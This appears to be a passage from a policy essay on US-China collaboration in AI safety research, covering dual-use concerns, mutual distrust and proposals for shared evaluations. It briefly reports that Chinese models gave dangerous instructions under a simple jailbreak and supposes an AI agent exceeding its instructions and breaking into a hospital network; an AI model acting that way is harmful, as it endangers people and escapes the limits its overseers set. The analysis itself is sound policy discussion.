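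Some of the subjects were sensitive. In 2022 a researcher at the German military's university in Munich co-wrote a study with a Chinese military university on extracting data from remote sensing images, which is a step towards automated targeting. A year earlier, a researcher at the University of Huddersfield worked with a university in Xi'an on detecting "abnormal" behaviour in surveillance video. The Xi'an university runs joint laboratories with China's police ministry. About half of all the papers disclosed their funding, and 80% of those had Chinese money.

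Safety research can also aid surveillance and censorship. A defence that helps a classifier recognize an altered photograph of a dog might also help a surveillance camera recognize a person in disguise. The training that teaches a chatbot to refuse questions about poison can also teach it to refuse questions about a massacre. Publishing the results doesn't fully answer the objection because, as MERICS notes, partners also pass on knowledge while they work. A professor at a state university may have no say in how the government uses that knowledge.

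Other critics doubt that the two sides want the same thing. *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), from the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics, urges caution about claims that China cares about the same risks as the West. The usual Chinese term for AI safety also means AI security, so some of the apparent agreement may be only in the wording. Alex Colville of the China Media Project argues that outsiders can't assume Chinese scientists are able to change state priorities. He quotes an official commentary that presents China's AI safety framework as a way to win international trust so that Chinese AI can "expand globally". In Colville's tests, models from DeepSeek and Alibaba gave dangerous instructions in response to a simple, old jailbreak.

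MERICS doesn't recommend cutting ties. It argues that Europe would lose valuable research and that people in China could still read most European results. It says governments should judge both the partner and the subject. Its figures cover AI in general, including medical and environmental work, so they don't show that 44% of the papers helped the military. They could also understate the links, because MERICS left Tsinghua out of the risky group even though it says the university does important military AI research and trains military students.

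Judging both the partner and the subject is better than relying on either alone. Under that test, a benchmark of chatbot refusals with Fudan would be acceptable, but work with a military university on recognizing disguised vehicles would not. Bucknall and colleagues intend their framework to supplement existing checks on partners, so they could accept both results. Colville's jailbreaks can also be used to argue for cooperation, because weak safeguards on widely used Chinese models are a good reason to study those safeguards with people who know the models well. Joint technical work is also one way to find out whether the two sides mean the same thing by "safety", because they have to agree on which answers count as unsafe.

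### Safety as a form of containment

Chinese partners have their own reason for distrust. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development on safety grounds. He also proposed measures against China that would "widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years, as quoted in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

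From Beijing's perspective, the suspicion is reasonable. Anthropic asks for cooperation on safety while refusing Chinese customers and supporting limits on chips. If a Chinese researcher helps show that a Chinese model is easy to jailbreak, an American official can cite the result as grounds for banning the model. Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance, told Global Times that Amodei wanted tighter restrictions to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage.

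This suspicion extends beyond officials and state media. Irene Zhang's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) describes a widely read post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI available to everyone. Readers in China's online technology communities overwhelmingly supported the post. Zhang concludes that the Chinese group in closest contact with American AI researchers is coming to see them as motivated only by anti-Chinese ideology. She thinks this misreads many Americans, who sincerely believe both that AI is dangerous and that democracies should lead in it. Their sincerity does little to reassure China, however, because they still want to slow its progress.

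ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) points out that Amodei also said global limits would require cooperation with China. Four months before criticizing the essay, Xiao (2026) had also supported cooperation in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, proposing joint discussions of evaluation and safety testing and naming AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as shared dangers. Xiao objected to treating every part of AI governance as "technological containment". Western researchers could answer part of that objection by testing American and Chinese models together and publishing both sets of results.

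### What each side would not know

Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du, whom the 2026 Singapore Consensus lists at Zhejiang University, argue in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that the United States has a security interest in cooperating with China even if it neither trusts China nor shares its frontier models. A cyberattack by an AI system, they say, could spread through software that both countries use. They also say each side hides its failures because a laboratory that reports one makes everyone else safer but bears the consequences itself and may show attackers where it is weak.

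Ignorance of how AI agents can fail is especially dangerous in a crisis. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network by mistake, Chinese officials who had never heard of agents exceeding their instructions might take it for an attack. Xiao argues more generally that governments may find it hard to tell a malfunction from a hostile act.

Former American officials have made a more self-interested case for safety talks, arguing that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese participants a reason to say less.

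How much each side would miss without cooperation depends on the kind of failure. Western researchers can download many Chinese models and test them without a partner, whereas a professor in Beijing can't open a Claude account. Refusing to cooperate therefore leaves Chinese academics knowing less about American models than Western researchers know about Chinese ones. Neither side can see what goes wrong inside the other's laboratories during training or before release. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, American officials floated the idea of asking laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information. Such reports would cover these internal failures, which benchmarks can't reveal.

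### How Chinese and Western authors revised the list in 2026

Two publications from 2026 treat evaluations more favourably than Bucknall and colleagues did. In the Singapore Consensus, Casper and Mindermann cite the earlier paper's framework to support their claim that safety research is often an "area of mutual interest", and compare it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share. Like the earlier paper, they list verification and risk-management standards as examples, but they add certain risk evaluations. They single out risk thresholds as something rivals could gain from sharing. The support is only partly independent, because Mindermann co-wrote the earlier paper and Bucknall contributed to the Consensus. But the steering committee's members from Chinese institutions did receive the draft for comment.

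Chinese researchers had more control over the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. Yi Zeng, China's nominee to the International AI Safety Report's panel, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, and the writing group was entirely Chinese. They put coordinated model evaluations first among their proposals and verification second. Coordinated evaluations would let countries compare and review each other's evidence. They also assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Bucknall and colleagues count incident reporting among the low-risk protocols, so the danger of sharing secrets is probably not the main obstacle to it.

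The World Internet Conference group left military uses out of its study, so it does not address the concerns MERICS raised. Neither publication checked the four risks against what happened after past collaborations. Researchers could do this by tracing which later products, patents or weapons programmes drew on the joint safety papers published since 2017.
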